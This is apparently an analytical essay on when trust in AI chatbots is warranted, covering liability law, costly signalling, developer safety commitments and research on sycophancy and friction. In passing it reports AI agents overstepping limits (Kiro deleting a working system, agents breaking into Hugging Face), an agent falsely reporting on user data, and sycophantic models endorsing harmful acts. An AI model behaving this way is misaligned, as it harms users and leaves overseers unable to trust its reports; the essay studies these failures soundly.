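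Löhr's example is strongest for a device that learns from its owner and for errors that do no serious damage. Holding a company responsible for its chatbot's advice on medicines is much less odd, particularly if the company advertises the chatbot for that purpose. Löhr also accepts that a new law can fill a responsibility gap. A legislature can make the company pay whether or not the company asserted anything in the philosophical sense.

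### When a penalty is large enough

Making the company pay will change its behaviour only if it expects to pay enough. Suppose it can gain *G* by cutting a corner, with probability *p* of being caught and made to pay *L*. A company that cares only about money is deterred when *pL* > *G*. If it would save 1 million by skipping its tests on drug interactions and has a one in ten chance of being caught, *L* must exceed 10 million to deter it.

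The probability is often low because a patient has to notice that she was harmed, trace the harm to the chatbot, and win her case. If half of injured patients notice, 40% of those identify the cause, and half of those recover their losses, *p* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1. A small company also can't lose more than it has. If it has assets of 3 million and *p* is 0.1, liability won't deter it from taking a shortcut that saves more than 300,000.

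*p* can fall further as people use an AI system more. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how AI can make more decisions with little extra effort, while investigating a disputed one still takes a person's time. If a company answers a hundred times as many questions with the same number of people to investigate complaints, the chance that anyone looks into a given error could fall from 0.1 to 0.001. The loss needed to deter the same shortcut would then rise from 10 million to 1 billion.

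A company can make this calculation and respond by paying for more tests, restricting what the chatbot will answer, or delaying a release. The chatbot makes no such calculation on its own behalf when the patient asks her question. DeBardeleben would point out that even if the chatbot could predict that a wrong answer would cost the company 10 million, predicting the loss is different from bearing it. The prediction would affect the answer only if the company had trained the chatbot to give weight to such losses.

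### What the law now requires

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt followed incorrect advice from the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and Air Canada refused him the discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this, held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$812.

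The ruling settles who must pay in a simple case, though the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The ruling is a weak deterrent. If every misled customer lost C$812 and one in ten recovered it, a wrong answer would cost the airline about C$81 on average, and a C$1 million repair would pay for itself only after preventing about 12,300 wrong answers. Medsker and Virmani add that Moffatt's case was unusually favourable, with a distinct loss, an obvious cause and a tribunal able to hear it.

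European law will soon make some larger claims easier. Member states must write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules raise *p* in the deterrence condition. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects introduced by updates under its control, which matters for chatbots that change every few months.

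The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's. It may not cover all bad medical advice either, because its recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older directive against a woman who had followed a newspaper's health tip, which mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot generates its advice by running software, so a court might treat it differently, but until one decides, the patient can't be sure she would have a claim.

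The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI when the claimant has to prove fault. Medsker and Virmani describe a wider retreat, since the EU has also postponed much of its AI Act's enforcement to 2027 and 2028. The delay doesn't cover general-purpose models, the large models that most chatbots run on. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from their providers, evaluate the models, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

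A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million, so even a one in ten chance of the maximum fine would outweigh any gain below €60 million. But the Commission can impose such fines for breaches of the Act's duties, not for each wrong answer, and the money doesn't go to the patient. How much the rules deter companies will depend on how often the Commission uses these powers, which it has held for only a few weeks.

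### Bridges and the people who build them

People trust bridges even though they can't blame them, which seems to be a problem for the view that trust requires accountability. The usual reply is that we can blame the engineers. DeBardeleben discusses a version of this reply for autopilots and medical devices. He accepts that people and organisations should carry the blame, but adds that their liability must lead to controls before the system acts. Otherwise, it will only help to settle who pays afterwards.

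The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. People are right to walk across Roman bridges whose builders nobody can sue, because the bridges have stood for centuries and somebody inspects them. When the bridges were new and had no track record, accountability gave their builders a reason to be careful. An AI model that its maker will replace within months is more like a new bridge than an old one. So accountability can make up for part of a missing track record, but a long enough record can make accountability unnecessary.

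Bridge engineers can also calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, but the makers of learning systems often can't predict their systems' behavior as well. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift learned, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer for the delay. Liability without fault avoids the question of blame, and a company that must pay for failures it can't predict still has a reason to release the system later or give it less to do.

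Whether the accountable person could have prevented the harm also matters. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by deleting and rebuilding a working system that it was supposed to repair. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The engineer had no chance to interrupt the agent, so blaming him could do little to prevent another outage like it, but better rules on permissions could help prevent one.

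Companies can create the same problem by putting a person in charge of more decisions than anyone could check. The Stanford essay cites reports that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, compare finding errors in fluent AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. They would divide accountability along the supply chain between the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it and the user. This is fairer than blaming whoever is closest to the harm, but unless each party's share is clear in advance, an injured patient may find the two companies blaming each other.

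### Agents that give their own account

Percy and d'Avila Garcez also think that sufficiently autonomous agents will need to be held accountable much as other users are. Cranefield and Oren are more specific about what this could involve, and want agents that can account for their actions, ask other agents to do the same, and change their behaviour as a result.

They imagine robots working after an earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to one on a rescue mission and runs into an obstacle missing from its map. Wounded people get worse while they wait. The human operator asks the delivery robot why it didn't request a new aerial survey, and it replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots. Later, mapping drones begin to fail because the operator has postponed their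 maintenance, and a supervisor calls the operator to account in turn.

The scenario shows how answerability could improve a system even when nobody pays damages or loses a licence. But it is fictional, and the robots' accounts are true because Cranefield and Oren wrote them that way. Replit's agent gave a false account when its user asked about his data. People would therefore have to check an agent's account against records the agent can't alter.

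Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. That would work if the agent's designers had given it a goal that the sanctions would obstruct. DeBardeleben doubts that designers should give it such a goal, because an agent with a strong interest in keeping its authority might hide its mistakes.

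## The view that trust rests on costly signals

On the view that trust rests on costly signals, a patient deciding whether to trust a company's chatbot should look for evidence that a careless company would find too expensive to copy. She learns nothing from a statement on the company's website that the chatbot was thoroughly tested, because a company that skipped the tests could publish the same statement at no greater cost. A costly signal may show that a company is careful without giving it any new reason to be.

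### How a cost can carry information

The economic theory of signalling began with Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, which considers an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. In his example, workers in one group produce 1, workers in the other produce 2, and education changes neither figure. But *y* units of education cost the less productive workers *y* in money and effort, and cost the others only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *k* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't study if 2 − *k*, their pay minus the cost of *k* units, is less than 1. The others will study if 2 − *k*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *k* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then correctly infer each applicant's productivity from their education.

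The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a developer, and that a certain signal costs a careful developer 6 and a careless one 15. The careful developer would gain 4 by sending it and the careless one would lose 5, so only the careful one sends it and the public can tell them apart. If the cost falls to 1 for both, each gains 9 by sending the signal, so both send it and the public can no longer tell them apart. Raising the cost equally for both doesn't help, because both would send it at a cost of 6 and neither would at 15. The signal separates the two developers only if it costs the careful one less than 10 and the careless one more than 10.

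Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, an employer who demands 1.9 units of education learns no more than one who demands 1.1, but the productive workers bear a higher cost. Even careful developers may prefer that there be no signals. If four in five developers are careful and the public trusts every developer in proportion to that share, each gets 8 without spending anything, while a careful developer who sends a signal that costs 6 gains only 4.

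The employer in Spence's model eventually finds out how productive the workers are, and keeps trusting the qualification only if experience confirms its value. A patient may never find out which advice harmed her, so the public could keep believing in a signal long after careless companies had learned to send it.

### When cheap talk can inform

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. It can still be informative if the two sides want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different preferences. They found that the sender reveals only a rough range containing the truth, and that the report can be more precise when the preferences are closer.

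In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version that we can apply to a company describing its own chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's reliability is between 0 and 1, and a user considers every value equally likely. She wants her reliance on the chatbot to equal its reliability, while the company wants her reliance to be 0.1 higher. The company can't credibly report the exact figure, because it would always be tempted to exaggerate a little.

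The company can, however, credibly say whether the chatbot's reliability is above or below 0.3. If it says "below", she assumes 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and if it says "above", she assumes 0.65. A company whose chatbot has a reliability of exactly 0.3 would like her to assume 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Companies with worse chatbots prefer her to assume 0.15 and companies with better ones prefer 0.65, so none of them gains by lying. If the company wanted only 0.05 more reliance than she did, it could credibly place its chatbot in one of three grades. If it wanted 0.25 more, nothing it said would inform her.

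Talk can be uninformative even when the company's and the user's interests coincide completely. If the user ignores everything the company says, the company has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the user then has no reason to start listening. Wolitzky calls this a "babbling equilibrium", and one exists in every cheap-talk game.

Cheap talk can also be informative when the sender always wants the same thing. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and only wants to make a sale, and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. In the example, an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer benefits too. A company that always wants the patient to use its chatbot might likewise tell her truthfully that it is better on ordinary tablets than on herbal remedies. She could reasonably believe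 the comparison while ignoring the company's boasts. But Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust. If the company earned slightly more from questions about herbal remedies, it would have a reason to recommend the chatbot for those instead.

### Confidence, compassion and guilt

A chatbot can produce "I am certain" as easily as "I am not sure", whether or not its answer is right. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that AI can also imitate signals of quality that used to take a lot of work to produce. A well-organised answer full of references once suggested that somebody had spent hours on it, but a model can write one in seconds, and the references may be wrong. Such an answer is like the signal whose cost fell to 1 for both developers.

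The user then has to do the checking. Checking everything takes up much of the time she hoped to save, but if she checks nothing, she may pass mistakes on to others. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by skipping the checks but everyone is worse off if all do. The argument is theoretical and comes with no data, but it identifies a bad incentive for companies, which may win more users by making a chatbot look trustworthy, for instance through sycophancy, than by improving it.

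Still, a message doesn't have to be costly to be informative. A thermometer's reading isn't costly to produce, and people believe it because the temperature causes it. A chatbot's expressions of confidence would be informative too if a developer trained them to match its accuracy. Testers could collect the answers it marked as 90% certain and check whether about 90% were right. If they were, the test record would give the patient good reason to take the chatbot's confidence seriously, even though expressing it wasn't costly.

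Displays of emotion are harder to test in this way. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, imagines a driver whose car has broken down on a deserted road. One stranger offers help with a warm smile and a concerned tone, and another offers it in a monotone with a blank face. Masotti expects the driver to trust the first stranger more, and thinks this is usually reasonable because most people who show compassion do care. Showing guilt affects trust in a similar way. If a friend who has gossiped about you apologises in a flat voice, you doubt that she will stop.

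Chatbots can display compassion and guilt without having either. Users rely on a connection between displayed emotion and trustworthiness that doesn't exist in these systems, which Masotti calls the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap. In one of his examples, Alan tells a chatbot called FriendGPT about his poor mental health. It replies that hearing about his troubles hurts and that it will be there when he needs it. Masotti accepts that FriendGPT may support Alan reliably, but its kind words are no evidence that it will, and its owner could alter it or shut it down.

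The same apology can be good evidence from a friend and useless from a chatbot. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your friend will stop gossiping. If 80% of people who are going to reform show convincing guilt, and only 20% of the others can, her guilt raises your estimate to 80%. But if a company has trained its chatbot to apologise after 95% of complaints, whether or not the fault will recur, the apology doesn't change your estimate of whether it will. People fake emotions too, and Masotti thinks we can rely on displays of feeling only because such manipulators are uncommon.

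Masotti considers two remedies. One is for companies to remind users regularly that a chatbot feels nothing, but this may not work well. In a 2001 study, Sherry Turkle and colleagues showed thirty children the inner workings of a robot called Cog, and within minutes the children were treating it as a playmate again. Adults may be less easily charmed, but in experiments they have been polite to computers that they say have no feelings.

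The other remedy is to make a chatbot's emotional displays match its behaviour, so that it expresses lasting support only if it will go on providing it and its owner guarantees this. The displays would then be informative. This would be difficult, partly because expressions of emotion mean different things in different cultures, and the guarantee would last only as long as the owner chose to honour it.

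### Cheap talk between language models

Language models increasingly exchange messages with each other, and these can affect what the models do even when the messages aren't binding. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (September 2026) tested this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, using four fairly small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, which ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to a game in which the players' interests agreed. The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business matter or a social one. For every combination of model, game and presentation, they ran 100 pairs with messages and 100 without, or 19,200 pairs in all. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence to its partner before choosing, and was free to act differently from what it had said.

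Lorè and colleagues found that agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Across 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five. All five reversals occurred when the researchers presented the game as a social or team matter. Two models, Qwen and Granite, account for most of the average effect. Without messages, they switched more than 90% of the time, often alternating in every round.

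The agents also earned more on average when they could talk. But the experiment measured how steadily they acted, not whether they told the truth, and an agent that betrays its partner in every round is perfectly steady. Some of the effect may not depend on what the messages said. When the researchers replayed recorded games with irrelevant text in place of the partner's message, it steadied the choices of one model, Falcon, about as much as the real message did. So the experiment shows that cheap talk can make these models more predictable, but it gives an agent little reason to believe what its partner promises. Larger models may behave differently.

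### Cues that cost the developer something

If a chatbot's words are too easy to produce to show much, its developer could offer a signal that takes more effort or money. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) use "trustworthiness cue" for any information in a system that affects how far users trust it, from an accuracy figure to the look of the page. Many people rely on weak cues. Liao and Sundar cite a survey in which 2,500 people judged websites and mentioned design more often than anything else.

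Liao and Sundar want cues to be truthful, to reflect something relevant about the model, and to lead users to trust it to the right degree. To discourage untruthful cues, they borrow the idea from evolutionary biology that animals can rely on signals that would be too burdensome for a weaker animal to produce. They recommend "expensive trustworthiness cues", such as audit trails, thorough documentation and certification by an established review board.

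Liao and Sundar define expense as any investment a developer must make to present the cue believably. That is too broad by Spence's standard, because a cue distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if it costs the careless ones more. Features that let users customise a system, which are also on their list, may cost careful and careless developers the same. Certification is better because a careless developer has to improve its product or risk failing.

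The cost of producing a cue may discourage lying, but an expensive cue can mislead people even when it is truthful. Liao and Sundar say that a user-friendly visual explanation of a model's decisions costs more to produce than an accuracy figure, but Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers.

### What developers' commitments cost them

Developers also make promises about how they will build and release their models. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes four kinds of cost that can make signals about AI credible. A developer can tie its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink a cost by spending money it won't get back. It can accept instalment costs, such as regular inspections, which continue for as long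 as it keeps the commitment. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it bears at the start but may recover later. Their examples include Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, which they regard as a costly signal of restraint.

Anthropic also tied its hands by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy was voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw the pledge by publishing a new version and accepting any damage to its reputation. A promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome is a weak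 signal, even if the company made it sincerely.

Dropping the pledge doesn't prove that Anthropic had become careless. If even a careful developer would lose 15 by pausing alone and gain only 10 from being trusted, careful and careless developers will both refuse to pause. Anthropic has also paused some work since then. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

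OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger signal than a promise, because the company gave something up. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI abandoned a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But OpenAI still has GPT-6 Astra to sell and could release the newer model later, so it may recover part of what it gave up. A careless company might also have held the model back for fear of another scandal, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI thought a release would be a mistake, but weaker evidence that it was acting out of concern for the public.

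In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The pledges are less than a month old, and such a pledge costs little until the evaluators arrive. After that, it could become a very good signal. Suppose a damaging public finding would cost a developer 20, and evaluators have a 30% chance of making one at a careful company and a 75% chance at a careless one. The expected costs are 6 and 15, so if being trusted is worth 10, only the careful company will let evaluators in. But if evaluators need the company's permission to publish, the expected cost is close to zero for both companies, and admitting them shows very little about whether a company is careful.

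The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest signal of the four at present. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though President Trump has called it "morally binding". Because all six companies signed the same document, their signatures don't show which of them are careful. Trump promised to name somebody to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". A company that broke the accord might face embarrassment and political displeasure. The accord would be more informative if the auditors could publish unfavourable findings.

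### Evidence that is hard to fake

An audit can be informative without being expensive. Suppose an independent test costs every developer the same amount, and careful developers pass it 95% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time. If half of all developers are careful, a pass raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to about 90%. The equal cost doesn't matter here because careless developers can't pay for a pass.

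Economists distinguish costly signals from cheap talk. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories assume either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can lie without consequence. Real cases often fall between these extremes. For example, a developer can put a false claim in a safety report but may face a penalty if a regulator checks it.

When developers can prove how good their products are, the public can also learn from their silence. Suppose three chatbots give dangerous advice in 1%, 4% and 10% of cases, and each developer has an audit that it may publish or keep secret. If all three stay silent, the public assumes the average of 5% for each, so the developer of the safest chatbot gains by publishing. The public then assumes an average of 7% for the other two, so the second developer publishes as well. Everyone can now infer that the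 third chatbot is the worst. Hila credits this argument to the economists Grossman and Milgrom, but warns that AI companies may prefer to attract users with superficial cues. The argument also fails if the public doesn't know that the audits exist, or doesn't become suspicious when a company keeps one secret.

A company may also stay silent because its customers can judge it for themselves. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2020) adapt Spence's model to employers who have some direct information about applicants. In their model, some able applicants skip education and find work with the better-informed employers. A hospital whose pharmacists can test chatbots might likewise choose a careful developer that spends nothing on signals. The patient can't run such tests, so she would have to follow the hospital's choice or rely on the signals that developers aim at the public.

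### Wealth, marketing and care

The main objection to relying on costly signals is that they may show only that a company is rich or good at marketing. A grand headquarters is expensive, but a patient cannot learn from it how the company tests its chatbot. Spence recognised the general problem that a signal's cost may depend on one kind of ability and not on another, so a signal that works for one job may be useless for a different one.

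A signal of wealth can even be misleading. Suppose there are 50 rich developers, of which 20 are careful, and 50 poor ones, of which 30 are careful. Sending the signal costs a rich developer 6 and a poor one 15, and being trusted is worth 10, so only the rich developers send it. A user who sees the signal should then lower her estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 40%. Liao and Sundar accept that expensive cues could marginalise small companies. If the small companies are the careful ones, users would lose as well.

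Marketing can be evidence of quality if customers soon find out which products are bad. Suppose people's trust is worth 10 a year to a developer, and a careful developer can expect to keep it for three years, while a careless one will lose it after one. An advertising campaign that costs 20 is worthwhile for the careful developer, which gains 30, but not for the careless one, which gains 10. This argument is much weaker for medical advice, because patients often don't notice when the advice is wrong. If the careless developer could also keep their trust for three years, both developers would pay for the campaign.

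A deposit would connect the cost more closely to care. A developer could give 100 to a third party and forfeit it if its AI agent caused a serious failure. If the chance of this is 6% for a careful developer and 15% for a careless one, their expected losses are 6 and 15, and a rich company has no advantage in reducing them. A small company without 100 to set aside could buy insurance, but this would show that it was careful only if the insurer could identify careful companies and charged them less. As with legal penalties, the deposit would work only if failures came to light. If people detected only one in ten, the expected losses would fall to 0.6 and 1.5, and both developers would happily post the deposit.

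Even a well-chosen signal can go out of date. The workers in Spence's example always belong to the same group, but a careful developer can dismiss its safety staff or rush its next model. A safety laboratory it built three years ago would look just as impressive afterwards. Trust based on the laboratory would survive the change, so it wouldn't be warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Evaluators who stay inside the company, or a deposit that it must renew for each model, would provide better evidence because a careless developer would have to keep paying.

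A careful company can still make a chatbot that is bad at some tasks, so a patient who asks about a herbal remedy needs to know the chatbot's record on herbal remedies.

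## Whether friction and disagreement earn trust

A patient may never see a company's audits, but she can see how its chatbot responds to her. If she says she is sure her two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot replies that they aren't or that it doesn't know, many people would trust it more. They might also think better of a chatbot that made her read the leaflet before it answered.

Two claims could justify these reactions. One is that a system's willingness to disagree, refuse or admit ignorance is evidence that it is trustworthy. The other is that friction in use, such as a delay or a prompt to check, makes the user's trust better founded. A system can have one of these features without the other. A chatbot could disagree only when it should without slowing anybody down, or it could be badly informed but come with excellent prompts to check. Both claims draw support from research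 on sycophancy, which examines what happens to people when a system doesn't disagree with them.

### What flattery does to advice

The fullest evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong in a conflict. Readers had voted against the poster in every case.

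On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a ratio to zero is undefined. In the requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the models' rate was 48% higher. That would be about 87% if the 48% is also a gap in points, or about 58% if it is a ratio. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, so only 885 of a typical model's replies to the 3,027 requests for advice counted.

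Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

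The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, in points on a seven-point scale. The trust questionnaire measured belief in the adviser's ability and belief in its integrity separately.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Trust in ability | Trust in integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
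| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.45 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more willing to come back to it with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A warm tone did not significantly change how people judged the conflict. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but sycophantic replies swayed them about as much when they thought an AI had written them.

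These results are ratings and intentions after a single exchange, and the effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. So they compare endorsement with criticism, and can't show how people would respond to an adviser that weighed both sides.

### Trust that moves the wrong way

Trust fails Jacovi and colleagues' test if it stays the same when the system gets worse. Here the adviser got worse and people's trust went up. A company that used customers' trust to choose between the two advisers would have picked the one that served them badly.

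Participants reported more trust in the sycophantic adviser's ability and integrity, and they often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". So they weren't trusting it only to comfort them, which a sycophantic model may do well for someone who has quarrelled with her sister. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they rated the sycophantic and critical models as equally objective. The flattery was often hard to spot. When one user asked about pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In the second experiment, people who thought their adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its flattery.

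A vote on Reddit also doesn't settle who was right, and nobody voted on the conflicts in the live chats. Some of those participants may have behaved well, in which case the sycophantic model was correct to agree with them. But if it would also have agreed with them had they behaved badly, its agreement gave them no reason to trust it more. Criticism from a model that would have criticised anybody gives no reason for trust either.

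### Friends, strangers and chatbots

In *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, the psychologist Anat Perry argues that social friction, such as uncomfortable disagreement, enables accountability and moral learning. If a friend tells you that you treated your sister badly, she is holding you to account, and you may learn how your behaviour affects other people. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction," Perry said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, but an adviser that always takes your side deprives you of the chance to learn from it.

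Perry's argument is about how friction helps the person who experiences it, so it doesn't show that whoever causes the friction is trustworthy. The participants' messages suggest that a chatbot can provide some of the learning, since more people apologised after criticism. It is less clear that a chatbot can hold you accountable as a friend might, by asking next week whether you have called your sister and thinking less of you if you haven't.

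In July 2026, *Science* published two letters about the study. In one, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect and described sycophancy as a predictable result of training models on users' preferences. But Meng doubted that highly rated online comments and expert replies represent ordinary conversation, in which people also flatter each other. Meng added that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

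Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human comparison is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their comparison because people often regard AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers instead. They left open whether people close to the user would agree with the user more or less often than strangers.

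Meng's objection could mean that the gap is smaller than 49%, but it doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply. Even if friends flatter as much as chatbots do, people know that a friend is on their side and can allow for the flattery. They are less likely to do so with an adviser they think is neutral.

### When disagreement is evidence

Whether a chatbot that disagrees deserves more trust depends on when it disagrees. Suppose half of the combinations of medicines that patients ask about are unsafe. A well-informed chatbot objects to 90% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. If it objects, the chance that the combination is unsafe rises from 50% to 90%, and if it approves, the chance falls to 10%. Another chatbot objects to 40% of the unsafe combinations and 40% of the safe ones, because its maker wants it to seem independent. Whether it objects or approves,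 the chance that the combination is unsafe stays at 50%.

A sycophantic chatbot might object to only 10% of the unsafe combinations and 2% of the safe ones. Its rare objections would be quite good evidence of danger, since they would raise the chance of it from 50% to 83%. But its approval would be almost no evidence of safety, since it would lower the chance of danger only to 48%. The chatbot said yes to the patient who asked about adding a second medicine, which should reassure her only if it would probably have said no to a dangerous combination.

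She can't learn this from seeing it disagree once or twice, because a developer can make a model disagree very easily. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. That may improve a model that agrees too readily, but it doesn't add any knowledge about medicines. Training a chatbot to object now and then as a matter of style costs a company no more than training it to flatter.

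Testers can check whether a model's disagreement depends on the facts. In the method described in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, researchers ask a model each question twice, once on its own and once with a mistaken opinion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions the model gets wrong both times cancel out, so the difference in errors shows how often the user's opinion changed a right answer to a wrong one. The same test with correct opinions would show whether a model abandons right answers in order to disagree.

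Personal conflicts often have no agreed right answer, but testers can check whether a model's advice changes when they alter details that shouldn't matter. Scientific American mentions a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which changing the pronouns or tone of r/AmITheAsshole posts could reverse a model's advice. If a chatbot criticises somebody only because the story uses "he" instead of "she", its criticism deserves no more trust than its praise.

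A similar test works for refusals. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that some users try to overcome a chatbot's refusal by claiming urgency or authority, or by appealing to emotion. If a chatbot refuses to approve a dose and then approves it because the patient begs, she learns little about the dose from the refusal. A better chatbot would keep refusing if she begged but reconsider if she said her doctor had halved the dose of her other medicine.

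Disagreement could also be evidence of trustworthiness because a company that releases a candid chatbot may lose customers. People in the experiments were less willing to return to the critical model. A developer may also give up some approval by teaching its chatbot to say "I don't know." *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Zhou and colleagues, who found that language models rarely express uncertainty even when they are wrong. Zhou and colleagues traced this to the human ratings that developers use in training, since raters had usually rejected answers that expressed uncertainty.

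But candour is a costly signal of care only if it would lose careless developers more customers than careful ones. It may not, because people often don't notice bad advice. Refusals can also save a company money by protecting it from lawsuits, so a chatbot's caution may reflect concern about liability rather than care for users.

### Slowing people down on purpose

The claim about friction in use is older than today's chatbots. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, for instance by making them wait for it or give their own answer first. This reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so companies that want good ratings have a reason to avoid those designs, much as they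 have a reason to keep sycophancy.

İnan and colleagues applied a similar idea to dialogue. They define "positive friction" as deliberate moves that slow a conversation down to get a better long-term result, even if the user finds them unwelcome. A system might ask a question, state an assumption or repeat the details of a request. They tested three such moves with a booking assistant, using another language model to play the customer. When the assistant used all three, its success rate rose from 56.4% to 62.8%, and the average conversation did not get longer.

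More friction sometimes lowered performance. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, asking questions raised the success rate from 51.5% to 59.0%, but using all three moves lowered it to 46.1%. İnan and colleagues think the system used up its limited steps by talking.

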